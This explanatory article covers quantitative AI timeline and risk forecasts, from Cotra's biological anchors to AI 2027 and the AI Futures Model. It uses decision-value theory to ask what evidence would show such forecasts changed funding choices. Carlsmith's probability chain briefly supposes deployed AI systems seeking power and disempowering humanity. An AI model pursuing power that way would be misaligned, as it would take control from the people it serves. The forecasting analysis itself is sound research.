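# Evidence that would show whether AI forecasting models improve strategic and funding decisions

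## What are quantitative AI forecasting models, and who might act on them?

A quantitative AI forecasting model calculates probabilities or dates for AI progress or AI harm from stated assumptions. These assumptions include inputs, such as how fast computing gets cheaper or how long a task current systems can finish, and a rule for combining them. Anyone who doubts an input can change it and run the calculation again. Many of these models produce an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined level of capability. Others estimate how fast AI would progress near that level, or how likely a catastrophe is.

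A fairly small group of people built the well-known models. Between 2020 and 2023, the main ones came from staff of Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The funder had a use for them because it was deciding how much to spend on risks from AI. Since 2025, the most discussed forecasts have come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo.

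### Models built on computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential of the early models, a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, which she defined as software that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. As she explained to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she started from the human brain, which she took to perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and made six guesses, the anchors, at how many calculations it would take to train a transformative system. The lowest is the number one brain performs in 30 years of growing up, about 10²⁴. The highest is the number performed by the nervous systems of all humanity's ancestors over more than a billion years of evolution. For three others, she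 assumed a neural network about ten times the size of a brain and extrapolated from how the computation needed for training grows with size, which gives very roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸. For the last, she based the network's size on the human genome.

Cotra then used her judgement to weight the six anchors, spreading 90% of her probability over them and keeping 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Finally, she projected better algorithms, cheaper computing and bigger budgets to find the year in which a developer could afford the training run, and treated that year as the arrival date. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These figures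 are now out of date. Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and algorithms went on to improve by about 200% a year against the 30% she had assumed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

Her colleague Tom Davidson built on this framework in 2023 to estimate how quickly AI would advance. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson assumes that AI capability rises continuously with the computing power used in training. His inputs include the computing power needed to train AI capable of full automation and the growth of investment. The model also includes a feedback loop, in which systems that automate part of research speed up the research that produces the next systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*,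 the main estimate was about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes, built a website where visitors can enter their own parameters.

### Trend extrapolation and the AI 2027 simulation

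A simpler kind of model extends the trend in past measurements. The most used measurements come from METR, a non-profit that compares AI systems with skilled people on the same tasks and reports a time horizon for each system. An 80% horizon of one hour means that the system succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster needs only three numbers: today's horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon that would count as the milestone. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculates that with a doubling every 170 days, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years, or between eight and nine doublings. Its author did not feel confident extending the trend that far.

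The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story draws on a simulation that uses METR's trend as an input. The clearest account of how the simulation works is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), in which a pseudonymous computational physicist goes through the code and objects to much of its structure. The simulation estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a steady doubling time and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

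The choice between those two curves greatly affects the forecast. One forecaster set the milestone at a horizon of a month and a half of working time, about ten doublings from 15 minutes. Ten doublings take 45 months at the steady pace, but about 29 months if each is 10% quicker than the last. (Eli Lifland, the other main forecaster, set the milestone at ten years.) The simulation then adds a few months for the system to become cheap, and shortens the whole path to account for AI speeding up AI research.

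The dates in the AI 2027 story are not the model's central estimate. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By June 2025, according to titotal, none of the authors had 2027 as their median year. A reader who took the story for the forecast would have planned for an earlier date than the authors expected.

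The group has since replaced that simulation with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model estimates how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, is needed to reach that milestone. At first, it based this estimate on METR's horizons. In August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They added two other yardsticks, company revenue and "coding uplift", which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Each author decides how much weight to give each yardstick.

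### Monte Carlo simulation

Every input in these models is uncertain, and a single run on best guesses doesn't show that uncertainty. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times, each time drawing every input at random from a stated range, and records how the results are distributed.

The August update contains a calculation small enough to show this. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a present coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and the answer is May 2028. Now suppose, for illustration, that the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5, 5 or 7 months, and the required uplift equally likely to be 10, 20 or 32. That makes nine possible runs:

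| Doubling time | Required uplift 10 | Required uplift 20 | Required uplift 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | June 2028 | February 2029 | July 2029 |

A computer that draws at random thousands of times will land on each cell about equally often. Three of the nine dates fall before the end of 2027, so the simulation gives a one-in-three chance of an Automated Coder by then, even though the best-guess run gave May 2028. Real models have more inputs and draw from continuous ranges, but the counting works the same way. If a new measurement ruled out the seven-month doubling time, the bottom row would drop out and the chance would rise to three in six.

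The spread is only as good as the ranges. If the true doubling time were 12 months, no number of runs would reveal it.

### Chains of probabilities

Risk estimates often have a different shape. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, split the claim that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and gave each a probability on the condition that the earlier steps hold. In his 2021 draft he put 65% on it becoming feasible to build highly capable systems that plan and pursue goals, and 80% on people having strong incentives to build them. He put 40% on aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, 65% on some of the deployed systems seeking power in high-impact ways, 40% on this growing into the disempowerment of humanity, and 95% on that being an existential catastrophe. The product is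 about 5%. (Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.)

The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the result is sensitive to its inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps, a change few people could argue against with much confidence, raises the result from 5% to 12%. Open Philanthropy included Carlsmith's work in a 2024 list of its staff's key writings on AI and said there that it has no institutional view on the subject. His 5%, like Cotra's 2052, was therefore one employee's estimate rather than the funder's official number.

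### Where the forecasts stood in November 2026

Current forecasts give much earlier dates than those made from 2020 to 2023, and they have changed quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring 2026 update, then to November 2027 in August. Using the same model in August, Lifland had a median of January 2030 and Brendan Halstead had a median of January 2029. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

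Then METR published an estimate that surprised all of them. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI progress there was running at very roughly twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as an AI so useful that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose access to it. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

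One of their methods was the row-dropping step from the table above. They kept only the simulated paths that matched the acceleration they had inferred from METR's estimate, and the median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But in August even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, so the filtered median rests on a small fraction of the original runs. Their headline forecast also uses several simpler extrapolations, which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

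The underlying evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Other forecasters drew milder conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that benchmark tasks are far tidier than real work, and that task horizons grew much more slowly in OpenAI's internal data for June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even the people most worried about AI takeover usually think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

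### Expert panels and tournaments

Expert panels and forecasting tournaments produce the same sort of number without a shared calculation. A panel asks specialists for their own probabilities and reports the median and the spread. A tournament asks precisely worded questions of many forecasters, often people with a good record on other subjects, and scores their answers once the outcomes are known. Nobody can trace a panel's median back to an input and change it, so a panel is less useful to a funder that wants to know what would alter the forecast. But panellists can allow for things that a model leaves out, such as a government halting development.

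In practice, models and panels overlap because models also rely on judgement. Cotra called the weighting of her anchors the most subjective part of the exercise, and the AI Futures authors publish "all-things-considered" forecasts that combine the model's output with their own judgement. Models and panels both give decision-makers a date or a probability. A panel is also the obvious cheaper alternative to a model, so a fair test of whether a model helps has to compare it with a panel.

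### The choices at stake

A funder such as a foundation has to decide how fast to spend its money, for example over five years or fifty. If transformative AI is five years away, money left unspent when it arrives may buy very little influence over the outcome. If it is forty years away, spending early gives up investment returns and the chance to learn what works before spending.

The funder also has to divide its money between quick and slow projects. In 2021 Cotra told Filan that the threshold that mattered most to Open Philanthropy was whether there was a plausible case for a probability in the tens of percent that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would put more money into AI risk and back particular institutions and technical designs, and it was already working on that assumption before her report. If the plausible window were 40 to 80 years away, slower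 work would become more attractive, such as programmes for high-school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and broad education that takes a generation to have an effect.

AI laboratories might use forecasts to decide what to prepare for, and at least one has a rule that a forecast can trigger before the predicted progress is measured. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold that the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

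Governments face the same problem over longer periods. Training inspectors, passing a law on independent audits and negotiating a treaty all take years. Officials who wait for certainty may therefore start too late, but if they act on a forecast date that turns out to be wrong, they may regulate systems that never appear. The AI Futures team wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is a far more drastic step than most forecasts would justify on their own.

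For individuals, the choice is usually about a career. A student can start a six-year doctorate or take a job in AI safety or policy now. A median forecast of 2028 would favor the job, while a median of 2050 would favor the doctorate. In November 2026, Mowshowitz advised distrusting any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

These choices depend on different parts of a forecast. A funder weighing generation-long education programmes needs the middle and far end of the distribution, while a laboratory planning next year's security needs the near end. When Cotra replaced her chosen weights with equal weights for all six anchors in her model, the probability of transformative AI within 30 years barely changed, but the probabilities for 5 and 10 years were quite different. Open Philanthropy cared most about the near end.

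## When does a forecast improve a decision, and when does it only persuade?

A forecast improves a decision when it leads someone to a choice with a better expected result than the one they would otherwise have made. The expected result is the average over everything that might happen, since nobody knows the outcome at the time of the decision. The forecast's decision value is the size of the improvement in expected result. A funder that would have backed the same project anyway gains nothing from the forecast.

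Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, worked out the standard formula in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Other researchers had tried to apply Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication to problems outside communications, mostly without success. Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities. Howard pointed out that if losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either contains the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. His own measure also counts the consequences:

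decision value = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[payoff of a | s] − maxₐ E[payoff of a]

The value of a forecast is the expected payoff of deciding with it minus the expected payoff of the best option without it. The expected payoff with the forecast is the highest expected payoff available given each possible forecast, averaged according to how likely each forecast is. This value is never negative for someone who knows how reliable the forecast is, because they can always ignore it.

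### A funder with two projects

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. Project A is quick, perhaps a course that trains people to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It is worth 10 if powerful AI arrives within ten years and 2 if it does not. Project B is slow, perhaps a new academic field, and is worth 3 if powerful AI arrives within ten years and 8 if it does not. The numbers are illustrative, and the units can be anything the funder cares about.

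If *p* is the probability that powerful AI arrives within ten years, the expected payoff is 2 + 8*p* for A and 8 − 5*p* for B. The two are equal when *p* is 6/13, or about 46%. This is the funder's decision threshold, where the better option changes from B to A. A's expected payoff minus B's is 13*p* − 6, so the expected loss from choosing the wrong project grows as *p* moves away from 46%.

The funder starts with a 40% probability that powerful AI will arrive in time. A is then worth 5.2 and B is worth 6.0, so it picks B. Suppose a clairvoyant could reveal whether powerful AI will arrive in time. The funder would get 10 in the 40% of cases where it does and 8 in the other 60%, an average of 8.8. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.8, the difference between 8.8 and 6.0. Howard used this value as an upper bound, because no real study of a question can be worth more than the certain answer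 to it.

A real model will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one returns either "soon" or "late" and is right 70% of the time, whether arrival is early or late. It returns "soon" 46% of the time (28% correctly and 18% incorrectly). After a "soon", the probability of early arrival is 28/46, or 61%, and the funder switches to A. After a "late", the probability is 12/54, or 22%, and the funder stays with B. The funder's average payoff is 6.88, so the model is worth 0.88.

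All of that 0.88 comes from the "soon" answers, because the funder was going to pick B anyway and a "late" changes nothing. A "soon" comes up 46% of the time and is then worth 1.91 on average, because at 61% A's expected payoff is 6.87 and B's is 4.96. In a similar example from *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, an investor who already prefers a high-risk stock hears from an expert that the market will rise, and buys the same stock.

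The same model doesn't help a funder that starts at 20%. A forecast of "soon" raises the funder's probability only to 37%, still below the threshold, so it picks B whatever the model forecasts. If it followed the model anyway, it would lose 0.46 on average compared with always picking B. The model would help this funder only if it were right more than 77% of the time.

The table shows the decision value of models of different accuracy for three funders. The third starts exactly at the threshold and can't choose between the projects.

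| Model is right | Funder starts at 20% | Funder starts at 40% | Funder starts at 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.88 | 1.29 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.94 |
| always | 1.40 | 2.80 | 3.23 |

The undecided funder gains about four times as much from a model that is right 60% of the time as the funder at 20% gains from a model that is right 80% of the time. The value of a timeline model therefore depends on who is using it, what choice they are making, and what they believed beforehand.

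The value also depends on what the funder would have consulted instead. Suppose the funder could get an expert panel that is right 65% of the time. The panel would be worth 0.56 at 40%, so using the model instead adds only 0.32. If the money and staff time the model requires are worth more than that, the funder should use the panel.

### Forecast quality and forecast value

In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy 1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster believes (consistency), match what happens (quality), or benefit people who use it to make decisions (value). Murphy argued that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if the measure used captures only one aspect of quality. The table shows a simple case of nonlinearity. For the funder at 20%, the model adds no value as its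 accuracy rises from 55% to 77%, but becomes more valuable with each point above that.

Highly accurate forecasts can have doubtful merit. In a classic example from 1884, a US Army sergeant named Finley published the results of an experimental tornado-forecasting programme. According to Murphy, Finley claimed that more than 95% of the forecasts were correct. But tornadoes are rare, so a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every day would also have been right nearly every time, without warning anybody. The same problem applies to timelines. If the true chance of early arrival is 20%, a model that always returns "late" is right 80% of the time. It is more accurate than the 70% model, but its forecasts contain no information because they are always the same.

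Doswell and Brooks explained in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* how a forecast can score better but be less useful. One common score is the detection rate, the share of real events that the forecaster predicted. A forecaster can raise it just by predicting the event more often. Suppose someone adjusts the 70% model so that it returns "soon" in 90% of the cases where AI does arrive soon, but also in 60% of the cases where it does not. Its detection rate rises from 70% to 90%, but its value to the funder at 40% falls from 0.88 to 0.36 because half of the "soon" answers are now false alarms. A funder that judged timeline models only by their detection rate would prefer the worse one.

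Doswell and Brooks also imagined a weather service that is always wrong, which would be very useful to anyone who noticed, since they could prepare for the opposite. They argued that intelligent users can benefit from forecasts of fairly low accuracy, as the undecided funder does in the table.

An accurate forecast is also useless to someone who can't act on it. A farmer usually gets less than an hour's warning of a severe thunderstorm, which leaves little chance to save crops from hail. The farmer can choose whether to buy hail insurance, but that choice depends on how often hail falls in the area. Similarly, a perfect AI timeline would be of little use to a foundation that has already committed its next ten years of spending.

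### Why probabilities help more than dates

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) uses a simpler version of the funder's problem. A precaution costs C and prevents a loss L if some event happens. The user should take the precaution when the event's probability exceeds C/L. If evacuating a city costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent in a hurricane, the governor should order the evacuation at any probability above 10%.

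Models of AI risk fit this version better than the two-project one. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk was about 5%, or 12% with somewhat higher inputs. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at 12% but not at 5%. If it costs a hundredth of the loss, it is worth taking at either estimate, so there is no need to argue about the inputs.

Palmer and Richardson measured a forecast's value on a scale from 0, for a user who knows only how often the event usually happens, to 1, for a user with a perfect forecast. If the funder's starting belief replaces the usual frequency, the 70% model scores 0.31 for the funder at 40% and 0 for the funder at 20%. Palmer and Richardson used the scale to compare two forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day in summer 2014. One was a single detailed run of the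 weather model. The other was an ensemble of many runs, which gives the probability of rain as the share of runs that produce it. The ensemble was more valuable for every ratio of cost to loss. The single run had no value to users with very low or very high ratios, who would have done better relying on the usual frequency of rain.

A funder with a 46% threshold needs the probability of arrival within its ten years, which a single date such as "2029" doesn't provide. This is a good argument for the Monte Carlo simulations in AI forecasting. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value". But the argument assumes that the probabilities are reliable. Weather centres can check theirs against thousands of past days.

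Palmer and Richardson also gave the best reason for treating accuracy as a stand-in for value. Averaged over users with every ratio of cost to loss between 0 and 1, value equals the Brier skill score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. This average is a sensible target for a national weather service because it has so many kinds of user. The serious users of AI timelines are a few foundations, companies and governments, each with a few large decisions to make, so an average over hypothetical users is a poor guide to whether any of them made better decisions.

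### When extra precision matters

Sceptics of funding more forecasting often argue that no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%. This is true of the funder with two projects, which picks A either way because both numbers are above 46%. Even a two-point change that crosses that threshold hardly matters. Going from 45% to 47% switches the choice from B to A, but at 47% A is ahead by only 0.11.

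Large shifts across a threshold matter. Going from 40% to 61% is worth 1.91, because the funder ends up well past the point where the projects are equal. So a funder should pay very little to refine a forecast by a couple of points, but may reasonably pay a lot to find out whether the right number is nearer 20% or 60%.

A difference of two percentage points also matters more when the stakes are very uneven. If a precaution costs 20 and prevents a loss of 1,000, the threshold for acting is 2%, so a user should act on a forecast of 3% but not on one of 1%. Such uneven stakes are common in catastrophic risk, so the argument that the difference between 63% and 65% matters little is weaker there than it is for timelines.

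By this argument, some heated disagreements between recent forecasts look unimportant to the funder. In August 2026, the three AI Futures authors' median dates for the Automated Coder spanned about two years, with the latest in January 2030. If the funder treats an Automated Coder as powerful AI, all three authors give more than 50% to its arrival within ten years, so the funder would pick A on any of their forecasts. For this funder, the disagreement worth paying to settle is with people who put most of their probability after 2036. But the two-year spread would matter a great deal to a laboratory planning its security for 2028.

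The threshold depends on the payoffs, and people may disagree about those more than about dates. If Project A's payoff for an early arrival were 20 instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 46% to 26%. This is roughly why some people think funders should plan for early arrival whatever the median date.

### When other options make the forecast matter less

A large uncertainty isn't necessarily worth resolving. The main example in the paper that Howard and Matheson reprinted is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Learning its exact cost would add only 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The rival bid is twice as uncertain as the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times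 as much because the company can respond by bidding just below it.

A funder faces several unknowns, including when powerful AI will arrive and whether the quick project will work at all. The second may be cheaper to find out.

A cautious option can also remove the value of a forecast. Suppose the funder finds a Project C that yields 7 no matter when AI arrives. C beats B's 6.0 at the starting belief of 40%. It also narrowly beats A after the 70% model returns "soon" (6.87) and B after it returns "late" (6.89). The funder picks C whatever the model returns, so the model adds no value, although a clairvoyant would still add 1.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to distrust plans that depend on one arrival date amounts to looking for a Project C.

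Some supporters of forecasting say the main benefit comes from the work of producing a forecast, such as asking precise questions and finding out where colleagues disagree. If the funder comes up with Project C this way, its decision improves by 1.0. But the gain comes from the discussion and would have been the same whatever number the model produced. A day of discussion without a model might have produced it too.

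The possibility of changing course later has a similar effect. Millner and Heyen (2017) asked whether accurate long-range predictions are valuable, or whether short-range forecasts can replace them when people can adjust their decisions as news arrives. In the two-project example, suppose it becomes obvious after a year or two whether powerful AI is coming soon, and the funder can then switch projects at a cost of 1. The funder starts with B, switches if necessary, and has an expected payoff of 8.4. The 70% model now adds only 0.10, compared with 0.88 when the choice was final.

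Long-range AI forecasts are most useful for choices that are hard to undo, such as spending an endowment or signing a treaty. They are less useful for some choices that people agonise over, such as whether to start a doctorate, because a student can leave after two years and by then will know much more about AI progress than they could have learned from any model at the start.

### Persuasive value

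Persuasive value is a forecast's power to change beliefs or win support, whether or not it is informative. It can be separated from decision value by replacing the 70% model with one that always returns "soon." This model contains no information, and a funder that knew this would ignore it. But a funder at 40% that believes the model is right 70% of the time would move to 61% and give up B for A. By its new estimate, the switch gains 1.91. The probability is still 40%, so the switch actually lowers its expected payoff by 0.8, from 6.0 to 5.2.

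The funder can't detect this loss by examining its own experience. The useful model and the useless one gave it the same answer, moved its belief by the same amount and led it to make the same switch. In both cases it would sincerely report that the model had changed its mind and improved its strategy. Even an honest model builder could produce a model that always returns "soon", by choosing a value that favors an early date for every uncertain input.

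One difference, in principle, is that an informative model could have given the opposite result. The 70% model raises the funder's probability to 61% in 46% of cases and lowers it to 22% in the other 54%, and the weighted average of those is 40%, the funder's starting probability. If a funder can predict before commissioning a model that the result will raise the funder's probability, either the funder should already have raised it or the model is not measuring anything.

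Kokotajlo's forecasts pass this weak test. His median moved from about 2027 to late 2029 and back again, and a process that could only return "soon" wouldn't have produced the later date. By contrast, the date in the AI 2027 story is the same for every reader and doesn't change with the evidence. Kokotajlo's revisions in both directions don't show that his forecasts are accurate.

The outcome of one decision is weak evidence of whether the model was any good. Suppose the model returns "soon" and the funder switches to A. Powerful AI then arrives within ten years 61% of the time with the 70% model and 40% of the time with the one that always returns "soon", so success is only about one and a half times as likely with the better model. Failure is also weak evidence, because in 39% of the cases where the 70% model returns "soon", the funder makes the right choice and still ends up with 2 when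 it could have had 8. Howard made the same point about his bidder, which could make the best possible bid and still lose the contract or lose money on it. Telling the two models apart with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 30 or 40 separate decisions, but powerful AI will arrive for the first time only once.

Demand for forecasts is also poor evidence that they improve decisions, because people buy them for other reasons too. *Economic Forecasts and their Assessment*, a 1983 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes forecasts as an "insurance policy" for decision-makers. If an investment goes wrong, the manager can tell an angry board that the decision was based on the best information available. The paper attributes much of the demand for economic consultants to this motive. *Forecasting and Planning*, a review in *Management Science*, likewise concluded that forecasting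 in organisations may serve several purposes, some unacknowledged and many in conflict.

A foundation or ministry could likewise use AI forecasts to defend a strategy it already preferred. For a related reason, Doswell and Brooks thought it was inadequate to ask users how valuable they find forecasts or how much they would pay for them. They thought the value of a forecast depends on what users' costs and losses would have been without it, which user satisfaction doesn't measure.

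Still, persuasion can do good. An informative forecast that nobody reads has no decision value, and people neglect real risks for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as the subject sounding like science fiction or no colleague having raised it. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence puts early arrival at 60%, but the funder is still at 40% because nobody there has looked at the question for years. The model that always returns "soon" moves the funder from B to A, which at 60% is worth 6.8 against B's 5.0. The funder gains 1.8 from an uninformative model. If the fair reading had been 40%, the funder would have lost 0.8 by following the same model.

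Persuading the funder can be worthwhile because the possible gain is bigger than the possible loss. If the fair reading is either 60% or 40%, persuasion produces a net gain on average as long as the chance that 60% is correct is more than about 31%. But the persuader needs some way to estimate that chance, and a model that always returns "soon" can't provide one. A persuasive forecast helps only if its message is right, so someone needs an informative forecast first. A vivid forecast also reaches both people who had ignored the risk and people who had already judged it correctly, and its popularity doesn't show how many of each changed their plans.

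## What record would show that a model changed a choice?

A model improved a decision only if it produced a forecast, the forecast changed what a decision-maker believed, the new belief led to a different choice, and that choice had a better result than the old one would have had. A particular kind of document would prove each of these four steps, but people who defend forecasting usually offer weaker evidence.

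| Link | What would prove it | What people usually offer |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | A saved copy of the forecast with its inputs, and the date when the decision-maker received it | The publication date and the number of readers |
| Changed belief | The decision-maker's own probability, written down before and after reading the forecast | A briefing or a citation |
| Changed choice | The plan or budget drafted before the forecast, next to the final one | A statement that the forecast "informed" the decision |
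| Better result | An estimate of what the abandoned plan would have achieved, next to what the chosen plan did achieve | A list of what the chosen plan produced |

A citation shows only that an author knew about the forecast, and authors often decide first and look for references when they write the decision up. A briefing shows only that officials attended it. "Informed by" can describe a forecast that overturned a plan or one that somebody mentioned in a meeting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs expert panels and forecasting tournaments, offers this kind of evidence when it points to citations in the International AI Safety Report and presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office. These show that important people saw its work, but not that anyone chose differently.

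The hardest link to document is the one from the changed choice to a better result, because the abandoned plan never happened. A funder can still write down, when it makes the choice, what it expects from both plans, like the payoffs in the two-project example. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the chosen plan achieved more or less than the old plan would have.

### Five tests of a single decision

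Whether a forecast changed a choice is a question about the cause of something that happened once. There is no second copy of the funder that never saw the forecast. Social scientists use a method called process tracing for such cases. They work out which dates, documents and testimony each possible explanation should have left behind, and then go and look. For a forecast and a decision, five tests are useful:

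- Timing: the decision-maker chose after receiving the output.
- Prior plan: a plan from before the output was different.
- Testimony: the decision-maker, and not only the modeller, names the output as a reason.
- Reversal: the opposite output would have led to the opposite choice.
- Rivals: no other event, such as a product launch or new money, would have produced the same choice by itself.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified evidence by how likely it would be to exist if an explanation were true and how likely if the explanation were false. In a "hoop test", researchers look for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the explanation were true. Not finding it nearly rules the explanation out, but many false explanations also pass the test. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would almost never exist if the explanation were false. Finding it nearly proves the explanation,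 but the explanation may be true even if no such evidence exists.

Timing is a hoop test: failing it rules out the forecast as the cause, but passing it doesn't confirm that the forecast changed the choice. The funder must have seen the forecast before deciding, but other events earlier that year could also explain the decision. Comparing the decision with the prior plan is another hoop test. If last year's plan already contained the same grants, the forecast didn't change the choice. If it didn't contain them, something changed the funder's mind, and the researcher still has to find out what.

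A model can change a decision without officials saying so, and their word alone doesn't settle whether it did. An official may leave a forecast out of the public explanation because it would sound odd, or include one because it sounds rigorous. A private memo written the week of the decision is much better evidence than an official's praise for the modeller two years later.

Reversal is necessary because a forecast has decision value only if different outputs lead to different choices. This usually can't be tested, because the decision-maker received only one output and can only guess what they would have done with another. The test becomes nearly decisive if the decision-maker wrote down beforehand what they would do for each output. For example, if a funder promised in March to switch projects if the forecast was above 46%, received a forecast of 61% in June, and switched in July, it is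 unlikely that they switched for an unrelated reason.

A researcher can always find another possible rival explanation, so they can only list the plausible ones and check each. Some of them are compatible with the forecast having mattered. For example, the forecast could still have mattered if a product launch made the funder pay more attention to it, but not if the launch would have led to the same grants without any forecast.

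Some illustrative numbers show the difference between a hoop and a smoking gun. Suppose an outsider gives a 30% chance that a forecast changed a particular grant. The hoop is whether the grant came after the forecast. It must have if the forecast changed it, and otherwise it was equally likely to come before or after. Learning that the grant came after raises the 30% to 46%, and learning that it came before lowers it to zero. The smoking gun is a dated memo explaining the switch. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a memo if the forecast caused the switch, and a 1% chance otherwise. Finding the memo raises the 30% to 90%, but not finding it lowers the 30% only to 26%, because most grants that a forecast did change would have no memo either.

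Passing all five tests wouldn't show that the choice improved. The funder who trusted a model that always predicts "soon" would pass them all, even though the switch left the funder worse off on average.

### A tournament that changed few minds

Few public cases have enough documentation to test. One of the best documented involves a forecasting tournament rather than a model, but the four links are the same. The Forecasting Research Institute says its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired a 2023 call for proposals in which Open Philanthropy offered to fund better AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. According to the institute, participants had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and their forecasts showed that their disagreements were not about benchmark progress. The institute says many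 of its other cases are confidential.

An ordinary tournament would work badly here because, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback on their accuracy and have few good proxies for long-run outcomes. The institute could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it also offered bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

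According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months in 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and the rest were experts. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered or natural pathogens, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. Astral Codex Ten described the hope that the experts would bring knowledge, the superforecasters would bring skill, and the two groups would argue until they converged on good estimates.

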